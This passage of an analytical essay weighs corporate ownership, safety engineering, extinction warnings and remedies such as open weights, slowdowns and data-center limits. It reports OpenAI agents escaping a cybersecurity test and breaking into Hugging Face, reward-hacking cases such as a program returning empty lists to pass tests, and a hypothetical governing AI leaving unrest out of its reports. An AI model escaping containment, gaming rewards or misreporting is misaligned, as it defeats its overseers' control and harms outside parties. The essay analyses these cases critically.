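Comparing OpenAI with a publicly or worker-owned laboratory that used the same methods could help separate the two explanations. If that laboratory's models failed in the same ways, shareholders would not be the main problem. No such laboratory is known to train models as capable as those of the leading companies, so we have to rely on weaker comparisons.

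Some cases suggest that reward hacking would happen even without commercial incentives. In 2016, when OpenAI's boat-racing agent went in circles instead of finishing the race, OpenAI was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects many similar stories, mostly from academics. In one, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US government, tested a program that repairs other programs by changing them at random and keeping the changes that pass tests. When they gave it faulty software for sorting lists, it made the software return an empty list, which counted as sorted.

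Public ownership might improve containment, but is not guaranteed to. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl and faced no competitors in its electricity market, yet a reactor there exploded during a safety test for which the operators had switched off some of the protections. The Soviet government had its own reasons for haste and secrecy. The people running a public AI laboratory in the United States could similarly feel that they had to beat China.

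The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made public one reported case of a system "going rogue", according to Fortune. But the institute tests companies' models, so its findings are weak evidence about what a public developer would produce. Its disclosure does suggest that an organization with nothing to sell may be quicker to publish bad news.

Workers who owned a laboratory could stop a dangerous test without asking an executive. The team that noticed the messages in May might have used that power. But worker-owners who share the profits would also gain from releasing a model early. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. They may have believed in him, but many also had shares they would soon be able to sell. Feminist political economists would ask which workers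 we mean. Data workers in Nairobi have less to gain from an early launch than engineers in San Francisco, and nobody proposes giving the data workers a veto.

These cases all suggest that rivalry and secrecy matter more than who owns the shares, but this is only my best guess and a poor substitute for an experiment.

### Khlaaf and safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, engages more closely with the technical problem than any other critic of the industry. She used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI and has audited nuclear plants. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that OpenAI built agents that could attack computer systems, taught them to collaborate, gave them an impossible task and then failed to watch them. She says that a badly built reactor can also run out of control "because we were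 negligent", and nobody concludes that the reactor is intelligent.

Safety engineers, in Khlaaf's sense, try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, whatever the cause. They list the ways it could cause harm, add barriers to prevent them, and have someone independent check their work. They don't need to know whether the system has intentions. Khlaaf wants mandatory audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, done by auditors the company doesn't choose, who can see everything they ask for.

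Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant's risk should never exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim far lower. He thought engineers should estimate a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide whether to accept them. At OpenAI, the people who wanted to run the test also decided how much danger it could pose to everyone else.

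This criticism is stronger than a general complaint about profit because it is specific about what OpenAI should have done. It is also compatible with the technical explanation, since an agent that uses means its developer never intended is misaligned even if the developer should have foreseen that it would use them.

Khlaaf's claim that basic precautions would have prevented the incident is plausible for July 2026, and OpenAI's own estimates support it, but it may not hold for later models. Unlike a nuclear reaction, an agent can try one way out after another and tell other agents what worked. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Khlaaf herself says that a determined human hacker can probably get into any system. Her proposal that companies stop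 trying to build such capabilities goes well beyond auditing the sandbox.

Khlaaf also disputes how the investigators read the evidence. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Khlaaf objects that the investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs, and that a model trained on old hackers' forums might write like a hacker. She is right that the agents' written reasoning is uncertain evidence of a motive. But the agents did break into Hugging Face, and a developer that can't explain why has more reason to worry about the next model.

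### If the owners are not in control

Critics who say that AI gives a few companies power over everyone else assume that the companies can direct it. If they can't, owning the most capable systems gives them less power than it seems to. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, though the case was mild because it could still switch them off once it knew what they were doing. OpenAI also kept most of its power over other people. It decided afterwards what the investigators could examine and when training would resume, and Hugging Face had never had any say in the test.

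A ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would be in a worse position. If he rewarded the system that governed a province for reporting little unrest, it might learn to leave unrest out of its reports. Human officials also lie to dictators, but some have reasons to tell the truth, and this ruler would have dismissed them all. His ignorance would not make the people in the province any freer, because the system would still be policing them.

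If nobody could correct such systems, no group of people would hold power, not even the former owners, so "extreme power concentration" would be the wrong name for the result. Concentration could still be part of the cause, because a few people would have put the systems in charge without needing anyone else's agreement.

The risk of losing control of their AI gives owners a selfish reason for restraint, which they would lack if it obeyed them perfectly and they could profit from using it to dominate others. But they have to notice the danger in time, and, like the owners in Pinter's model, they may ignore what their own systems add to everyone's risk.

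## The charge that extinction warnings serve the companies

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. AI company executives have given similar warnings for years, and many critics think the industry benefits from them.

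The critics make three different charges, often in the same breath. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

| Charge | Whom the warnings would have to influence | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| They distract from present harms | Voters, journalists, legislators, funders | People who hear the warnings do less about present harms than similar people who don't |
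| They advertise AI's power | Investors and customers | Buyers pay more because of the warnings, or company records show that executives planned this |
| They win companies a hand in writing the rules | Legislators and regulators | Governments cite extinction when adopting rules that companies wanted and that protect those companies |

Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over her paper on language models, has made versions of all three. In September 2026 she won the Right Livelihood Award for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and human agency, according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026). Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Alternativer Nobelpreis 2026 an Frauen aus Pakistan, Afrika, Georgien, USA* (2026) reports that the foundation also credits her with showing the harm that AI already does to marginalized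 people. The award doesn't settle why companies warn about extinction.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, Gebru told CNN that talk of hypothetical machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from other problems, such as discrimination by algorithms, decisions that nobody can inspect and the power of a few companies. Meredith Whittaker made a more moral version of the argument in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. This is a good objection to waiting, but someone can fear extinction and still want to stop biased policing today.

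The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* adds that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys, such as the Israeli army's targeting software. The article also cites an estimate that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If fear of extinction crowds out other worries, it could be doing so for many voters.

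The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

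This is the best evidence on the first charge, and it counts against the charge, at least for the public. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years. People can also worry about two things at once, while parliaments have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. An extinction hearing could displace one on hiring software even if every legislator cared about both. Testing this would require comparing what legislatures and funders did before and after they took up extinction with what similar bodies that never took it up did. It would also matter what the money would otherwise have paid for. Many donors to AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and if they weren't funding AI safety they might buy malaria nets rather than pay for bias audits.

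Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the "distraction argument" as one of two disputes that keep AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart. The other is a complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too vague for engineers to carry out. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They counted papers that matched only safety keywords as purely safety, and those that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics. They then mapped co-authorships, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

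About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Without the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field would rise to about 90%.

The two fields may be less separate than this suggests. By the same keywords, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Three of the 12 conferences also specialize in ethics or safety, so they attract people who do mainly one or the other. A map of co-authors can't show whether one field takes money or attention from the other. The paper counts are a little more informative, with 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Safety research has evidently not driven ethics out of these conferences, though nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without it. Much of what counts as safety here, such as making models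 reliable on unfamiliar data, has little to do with extinction.

### Safety as a decoy

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a more radical argument, comparing the AI industry to a magician who distracts the audience from the trick. In their account, the trick is to build a network of investors, executives, chips and data centers that gives a small elite power over everyone else. They describe five "decoys" that keep people from examining this network: safety, regulation, arguments over what AI really is, the belief that AI is inevitable, and talk of how it will disrupt jobs.

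Such a decoy also helps the industry grow. Researchers who study how to make a future superintelligence safe tend to assume that companies will build one, and their work gives the companies expertise and public trust. This can happen even if nobody planned it, and even if the researchers consider themselves opponents of the industry.

Safety works as a decoy partly because the word is vague. A company can use it to mean fairness with one audience and preventing extinction with another. Vertesi and colleagues note that safety can also set a company apart from its rivals, as when most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI took existential risk too lightly. They object that dealing with such risks has fallen largely to the people who will suffer least from AI. That objection is fair for harms like lost jobs or pollution, but it doesn't fit extinction, which would kill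 the executives along with everyone else.

Their argument doesn't support the first charge in its usual form. They believe attention to biased algorithms, and even to suicides in which chatbots played a part, can also serve the industry, because it leaves finance and ownership unexamined. They call these harms reprehensible and don't want to belittle the people who study them. But by their standard, Gebru's early research on face recognition could be as much a decoy as a paper on extinction.

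The theory is also hard to test. Vertesi and colleagues give examples but don't measure where anyone's attention went, and almost any company behavior would fit the theory. Under the theory, companies are creating a decoy when they ask for regulation and serving the project when they help dismantle it. The paper is more useful as advice to look at who pays for AI and who owns it. Some researchers who worry about catastrophe, such as Hadshar, already do this.

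### Do the warnings sell AI?

The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru, made the charge that extinction warnings serve the companies in 2023. If AI could take over the world, she wrote, "it must be something amazing". The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice of issuing such warnings "doom trolling". The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in September 2026, quotes both of them and responds to the charge.

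The advertising theory is somewhat plausible. In February 2019, OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too open to misuse to release in full, and the announcement got far more press than a routine release would have. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI released the full model in November, and the widespread misuse it had feared did not follow. But OpenAI had also set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, which gave Microsoft something to invest in, so we can't tell from the timing whether the warning helped attract the money. Internal emails could provide that evidence, as they did with the tobacco companies.

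Whether a warning helps a company sell its model also depends on what the warning is about. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is telling armies and security firms that the model has a skill they might pay for. If the company says the model may stop obeying its users, it is describing a defect, and a hospital looking for software to manage patient records would probably go elsewhere.

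The Nation grants that years of grim predictions have not stopped investors from giving AI companies enormous sums. In September it expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. But it sees no clear evidence that the predictions helped, and the public seems put off. The share of American adults who told the pollster Pew that AI made them more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The predictions may have little to do with that, since people also dislike AI for other reasons, but a marketing campaign that coincides with falling approval is not a clear success. Nvidia has profited more from the AI boom than any developer, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly criticizes talk of doom.

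The advertising theory explains the summer's hacking incidents especially poorly. Outsiders uncovered many of them, and the reports made OpenAI look careless, which was unlikely to impress investors.

Gebru still makes this charge in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), a podcast interview published on November 5. She says OpenAI and Anthropic were stepping up their warnings because they planned to sell shares and wanted defense contracts, then says they are using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Companies change their plans, so both statements could be true. But if the warnings are consistent with either decision, neither selling shares nor holding off is evidence of why the companies gave them.

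### Do they help the companies write the rules?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI developers and set safety standards. He told the senators that existential risk was among his concerns. Vertesi and colleagues point out that railroad magnates also learned to welcome regulation, because established companies that help write a law can use it against newcomers.

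A licensing system could favor established companies without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That adds 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion on training, but it is more than the entire budget of a start-up with $20 million. The established company might support the system even if the system did nothing for safety.

The fear of extinction has helped the companies less than this theory predicts. Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman proposed. Vertesi and colleagues recount that Altman echoed Joe Biden's order on safe AI, then supported Donald Trump's order on removing barriers to AI after Trump replaced Biden as president. Altman may never have wanted licenses very much, or he may say what the government of the day wants to hear.

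The companies have also fought rules that people worried about catastrophe supported. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down their models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared most newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic was more favorable after legislators amended the bill. The companies might have opposed it even if they wanted extinction warnings to produce laws that burden small competitors, because this bill burdened them instead. But it shows that warnings about catastrophe can lead legislators to pass bills the industry doesn't want.

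People outside the critical left make this charge too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in a post quoted by The Nation. Sacks wants governments to regulate AI lightly, which generally benefits investors in AI companies, so his accusation serves the interests of people like him, just as he says Anthropic's warnings serve Anthropic. To decide who is right, we would have to look at the rules each side proposes.

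The evidence for the third charge is better when the rules are voluntary. The Nation describes reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed setting up a standards body for their own industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Most of what he proposed in response was voluntary, and he was vague about regulation. Even binding laws can leave the companies a large role, as the European Union's AI Act does when it lets a company assess the risks of its own system, which it often does. In these cases the companies judge themselves, though lobbying and a shortage of independent experts may explain that just as well as fear does.

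### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru's best-known explanation for the warnings is about belief more than money. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a family of related ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. The name is an acronym:

- **Transhumanism**: people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- **Extropianism**: an optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism from around 1990.
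- **Singularitarianism**: machines will soon improve themselves so fast that everything changes.
- **Cosmism**: humans or their digital successors should spread through space.
- **Rationalism**: here, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, in which AI is a major topic.
- **Effective altruism**: people should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.
- **Longtermism**: influencing the very distant future is among the most important things we can do.

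In a joint appearance with Gebru, excerpted in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. Some people, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had ties to all of the movements it names, and listing them again for each person made the paper unmanageable. Gebru says she was mainly interested in eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

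Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic ideas about whose lives are valuable survive in these movements. They think the resulting AI harms marginalized people and concentrates power, while its makers avoid accountability by talking about safety and the good of humanity. They also make an engineering argument, close to Khlaaf's, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They would prefer that researchers build systems for defined tasks.

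The history is a weak argument against the warnings themselves, because an idea with an ugly origin can still be correct. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. The history is more relevant to values. If someone imagines a good future with trillions of digital minds but shows little interest in Kenyan data workers, it is reasonable to ask where that idea of a good future came from.

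The acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. The rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence, while many of the executives Gebru criticizes want to build it first.

The TESCREAL argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are marketing, because people who believe in an ideology mean what they say. In the Duran interview, Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She now hears in such statements a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. Someone could sincerely believe this and still benefit from persuading others of it.

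### Warnings that cost something

One way to test a speaker's sincerity is to look at what they give up by issuing a warning. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity became his to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. The Nation reports that two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, announced in September that they were leaving for METR and gave warnings like Coxon's.

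These people are unlikely to be advertising for companies they have left, and Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's case is less clear because he still works for Anthropic. He wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which would be an unusual admission in an advertisement. But he also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, which fits Gebru's description of the good guys well.

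Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, even though he considers extinction the greater risk. In his case, fear of extinction did not stop him from acting on a more immediate danger.

Gebru also made a sacrifice for her warnings, since her paper led to her losing her job at Google. If we treat sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, we have to treat both sides as sincere, though that doesn't make either side right. Prospect objects that journalists took Coxon and Hubinger at their word on the assumption that people who make a technology must know best, while treating outside critics as mere skeptics. This is a stronger objection than calling the two men dishonest. A researcher at Anthropic may know better than almost anyone what a model did in last week's test, but his estimate of extinction also depends on how governments would respond to a dangerous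 AI, and knowing the model doesn't make him an expert on that.

### When a self-interested warning is true

Even if extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests, the warnings may still be correct. The companies' interest is a reason to seek independent assessments of the risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

A company's profit motive can make its warning uninformative, but it does not make the threat less likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, you think there is a 10% chance that AI threatens human survival. If a company that profits from warnings would give one 90% of the time whether or not the threat was real, its warning is no reason to move your estimate up or down from 10%.

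Now suppose an employee who would lose a fortune by speaking out would warn you half the time if the threat were real, but only 5% of the time if it were not. The chance that the threat is real and he warns you is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The chance that it isn't real and he warns you anyway is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. His warning therefore raises the probability that the threat is real from 10% to 0.05/0.095, or about 53%.

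That answer is far too high if he belongs to a circle of friends who expect catastrophe whatever the evidence. If he would give a sincere but mistaken warning 30% of the time, the second figure becomes 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the answer falls to about 16%. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case here than the critics who call the warnings marketing. Making a sacrifice is good evidence that someone isn't acting from greed, but people who share an ideology can make sacrifices for the same mistaken belief, so ten warnings from such a group may be little better as evidence than one.

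The best way around the problem is to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so the company had no reason to exaggerate what AI could do. Critics can check such evidence without trusting a company or its former employees. The Nation reports that Gebru declined to discuss a popular account of the incident, comparing the request to being asked to show that the Cookie Monster isn't real. Even if that account made the agents sound too human, the break-in itself deserves a response from people who study the industry.

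Gebru's remark about the good guys is more convincing. Even if AI could kill everyone, it doesn't follow that the companies building it should decide what to do about it. If a chemical company warned that its new plant might explode, the neighbors could believe the warning and still refuse to let the company write its own permit.

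## Which remedies reduce both concentration and misalignment

If AI companies shouldn't set their own rules, someone else has to decide what they may build and how many companies may build it. People who fear concentrated power usually want more developers, so that each has less power, while those who fear misalignment often want fewer, because a small group is easier to supervise and may have less reason to race.

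Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 2% chance a year of a serious failure it can't contain, and that the failures are independent. With three developers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Racing between developers could raise the 2%. A regulator with 60 inspectors could send 20 to each of three developers, but only six to each of ten.

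But if the developers are of equal size, three would each have a third of the customers and ten would each have a tenth. If a failure harms only the failed company's customers, an average of 2% of customers are harmed each year either way. Ten developers are then safer, because each failure harms fewer people and the other nine companies can take over the work. If a failure can spread to anyone, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a small company can do as much damage as a large one, and ten developers are more dangerous than three because there are more chances of failure.

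A small group of companies is also easier to commandeer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) describes how the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House in September 2026. A regulator could monitor six companies, but a president who wanted obedient AI could also put pressure on all of them at once.

The most promising remedies therefore don't depend on changing the number of developers. Outside evaluators are the best example, provided the companies being evaluated don't choose them. The judgments in the table are rough because hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI companies.

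| Proposal | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up or separating companies | Reduces it | Worse if it adds competitors at the frontier, otherwise small |
| Public compute | Reduces it slightly | Better if it pays for independent testing, worse if it pays for another racer |
| Open-weight release | Reduces developers' power, not suppliers' | Easier to study, but impossible to recall |
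| Collective bargaining | Reduces it while the members are hard to replace | Small |
| Limits on data centers | Unclear, since existing owners may gain | Better only if the limits cover whole countries |
| Licensing | Moves power from companies to the government | Better |
| Outside evaluators | Reduces it if they check whom a model serves | Better |
| Internationally agreed slowdown | Shrinks leads, but needs a powerful enforcer | Better |

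### The two open letters of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24. They argue that open-weight models let start-ups, universities and public agencies use advanced AI without training their own or depending on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, they add, each becomes a single point of failure. The signers admit that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

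The safety argument for releasing a model's weights works for failures that affect only a company's customers. It is weaker for failures that spread further, because nobody can switch off every copy of a dangerous model. A developer could get some of the benefits of release at less risk by first selling access for several months, then releasing the weights only if outside testers found nothing alarming.

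Many of the signers, most obviously Nvidia, would also profit from open models. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models but joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not join, and said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means copying a model using its answers. The signers defend ordinary distillation as a normal way to improve models.

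On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They fear that AI will soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone can test the results. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they say that society may need "the option to buy time".

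The employees want governments involved because a company that slows down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company earns one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty for racing fixes this if each company expects to lose more than one point from it. If inspectors catch only half the cheaters, the penalty has to be more than two points. Better inspection therefore makes a slowdown possible with smaller penalties.

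A slowdown in frontier AI development could also reduce concentrated power. It would let followers catch up and make it harder for one company or country to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But enforcing it would require inspectors who know where every large cluster of chips is and can shut it down, and whoever commanded the inspectors could exempt their own clusters. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the executives of Apex AI gain power through a council that oversees all American AI development.

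Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues that the two letters seem opposed but would both leave a few companies in control. Open models would spread AI through the economy while those companies kept the data centers and the most powerful systems. The same companies could make themselves indispensable to writing the rules for slowing those systems down. Sam Altman had already given this argument some support on July 29, when he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*.

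Truthout is right that both groups of signers don't address ownership. Even if the US government granted everything in both letters, the same people would own Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. But a way to verify a slowdown would be useful whoever owned the laboratories, since the people running a public laboratory might also feel they had to race China. Worker ownership also wouldn't make a released model easier to recall.

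### Break-ups and public compute

A court could split one AI laboratory into two competing ones, which would each have less power but would add a competitor to the race. It could instead separate a laboratory from the cloud company that owns it, for example by making Google sell DeepMind. The number of laboratories would stay the same, and Google would have less reason to favor one laboratory over the others that rent its servers. But DeepMind would have to raise its own money for compute, and a company that must impress investors every year may rush more than one funded by search advertising.

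Neither kind of break-up looks likely soon. In September 2025, the judge who found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search declined to make it sell even its Chrome browser.

Governments could also buy computing time for academics and small companies, as the Open Weights signers want. Truthout calls this a familiar strategy, in which the public pays to build a market for technology that private companies control. The objection is fair, especially since Nvidia would probably supply many of the chips, but it is weaker if researchers use the computing time to check the companies' work. With enough compute and access to a company's models and data, a university could run the kind of independent tests that METR has asked for. If a government used the same machines to train its own frontier model, it would become another competitor in the race, and it would also command an army.

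### Bargaining over information

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, claim to have a remedy for both power concentration and misalignment. They start with an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero and its producers struggle to get paid. Copyright has kept the price up, and so has the work needed to extract useful information from large numbers of documents.

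When AI helps everyone analyze all public information, the people with the most money to act on it gain the most, and they can gain even more by pooling their money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold the wealth, information and market power. They think that winning such a contest would require setting safety aside.

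Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers pool their work under trusted representatives, who would negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses. The representatives could also withhold some information and use it to test models. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have too much political influence. They also think open models may mainly help people with the capital to exploit them.

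This works only if the companies need information they can't get elsewhere. Suppose losing a pool of news articles would cost a developer $100 million. The pool could charge nearly that much, unless a newspaper outside it covered the same events and would sell its articles for $10 million. Then the pool couldn't charge much more than $10 million. A pool therefore needs almost everyone in a field to join, but then an antitrust lawyer may consider it a cartel. Vincent and colleagues recognize this and want regulators to declare such pools legal. Even a complete pool can't take back what developers have already copied, or easily stop them from training on the answers of a competitor's model when that competitor has paid for the data.

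Bargaining over AI has worked for people who were hard to replace. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. The studios needed new scripts, but AI companies can keep using models they have already trained on old scripts.

A successful pool would move some money from AI companies to the people whose work they use. It might also leave fewer AI companies, because a flat fee adds to the fixed costs that already keep newcomers out. To address this, Vincent and colleagues sensibly propose letting everyone except the market leaders use some of the information freely. Still, payments may do little to limit the leaders' power. In September 2025, Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

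The argument about misalignment is weaker. Vincent and colleagues expect that companies working closely with data suppliers will choose data more carefully and predict harm better. But OpenAI traces much of the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack to training in which agents attempted tasks and earned rewards. Agreements with newspapers would not have changed that training.

The representatives could insist on safety measures anyway, such as constant monitoring of agents. Suppose a company offers a guild of 10,000 writers $50 million without that condition or $40 million with it. Insisting on the condition would cost each writer $1,000, mostly for the benefit of people outside the guild. Some writers would accept this, but a guild that kept making such sacrifices could lose members.

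The proposal to withhold information for testing is more promising. A group of hospitals could compare a model's advice with patient records it had never seen, so it could not have memorized the right answers. This would catch some bad medical advice, but not an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. Data workers who write and grade training tasks are better placed to notice scoring that rewards cheating, and a union could protect those who reported it.

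### Data centers on the ballot

Critics of corporate power and people who fear uncontrollable AI now agree on some remedies, and limits on data centers are the clearest case. In a 2026 column for The Progressive, longtime social-justice activists demand a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, transparency and the environment. They worry about surveillance and power over workers, but also about AI agents that broke out of their tests. An essay in Common Dreams makes the same case in some of the same sentences, so the two may not be independent. Its author once considered AI a secondary issue and now calls the race to build it the most urgent threat to humanity. The author targets data centers because they need land, permits, water and electricity, which gives the public a say it doesn't have over software.

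Senator Bernie Sanders has put both sets of concerns into bills. One bill, sponsored with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centers until the government met conditions on privacy, civil rights, jobs and the environment. The sponsors also want to prevent a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet", according to TechRadar's *Congress is way behind where it should be* (2026).

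People can agree on a remedy without agreeing on the danger. When Sanders renewed his call for a moratorium in November, Common Dreams also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who thinks there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. She wrote that the risk "isn't the software" but "the technofascists."

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a different count of 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

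The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) exaggerates in saying that all ten states voted to ban data centers. The votes were local, and many of the measures only limit a data center's size, often to 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. In many places, state law also protects projects that already have permission. Some measures are much stricter. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

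Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about misaligned AI. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organizer in Florida said people kept bringing up their utility bills. The votes will hardly slow frontier AI, since they cover only about one in 500 of the roughly 19,500 American municipalities, and a company can build somewhere else. The frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, so if compute became scarce, they could outbid other users before cutting back on training.

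The votes may even strengthen existing owners. The National Law Review expects data centers already running to face less new competition, which could let them charge higher rents. A national moratorium would have the same drawback on a larger scale, though it would do more to slow frontier AI development. The Progressive's version, which covers only capacity for training the largest models, would be hard to enforce because a company can switch chips from serving customers to training models.

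The elections did show that voters can still refuse these companies something they badly want. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones. The estimate comes from one side, but the companies' defeat would be striking even if their spending advantage were much smaller.

### Who gives out the licenses

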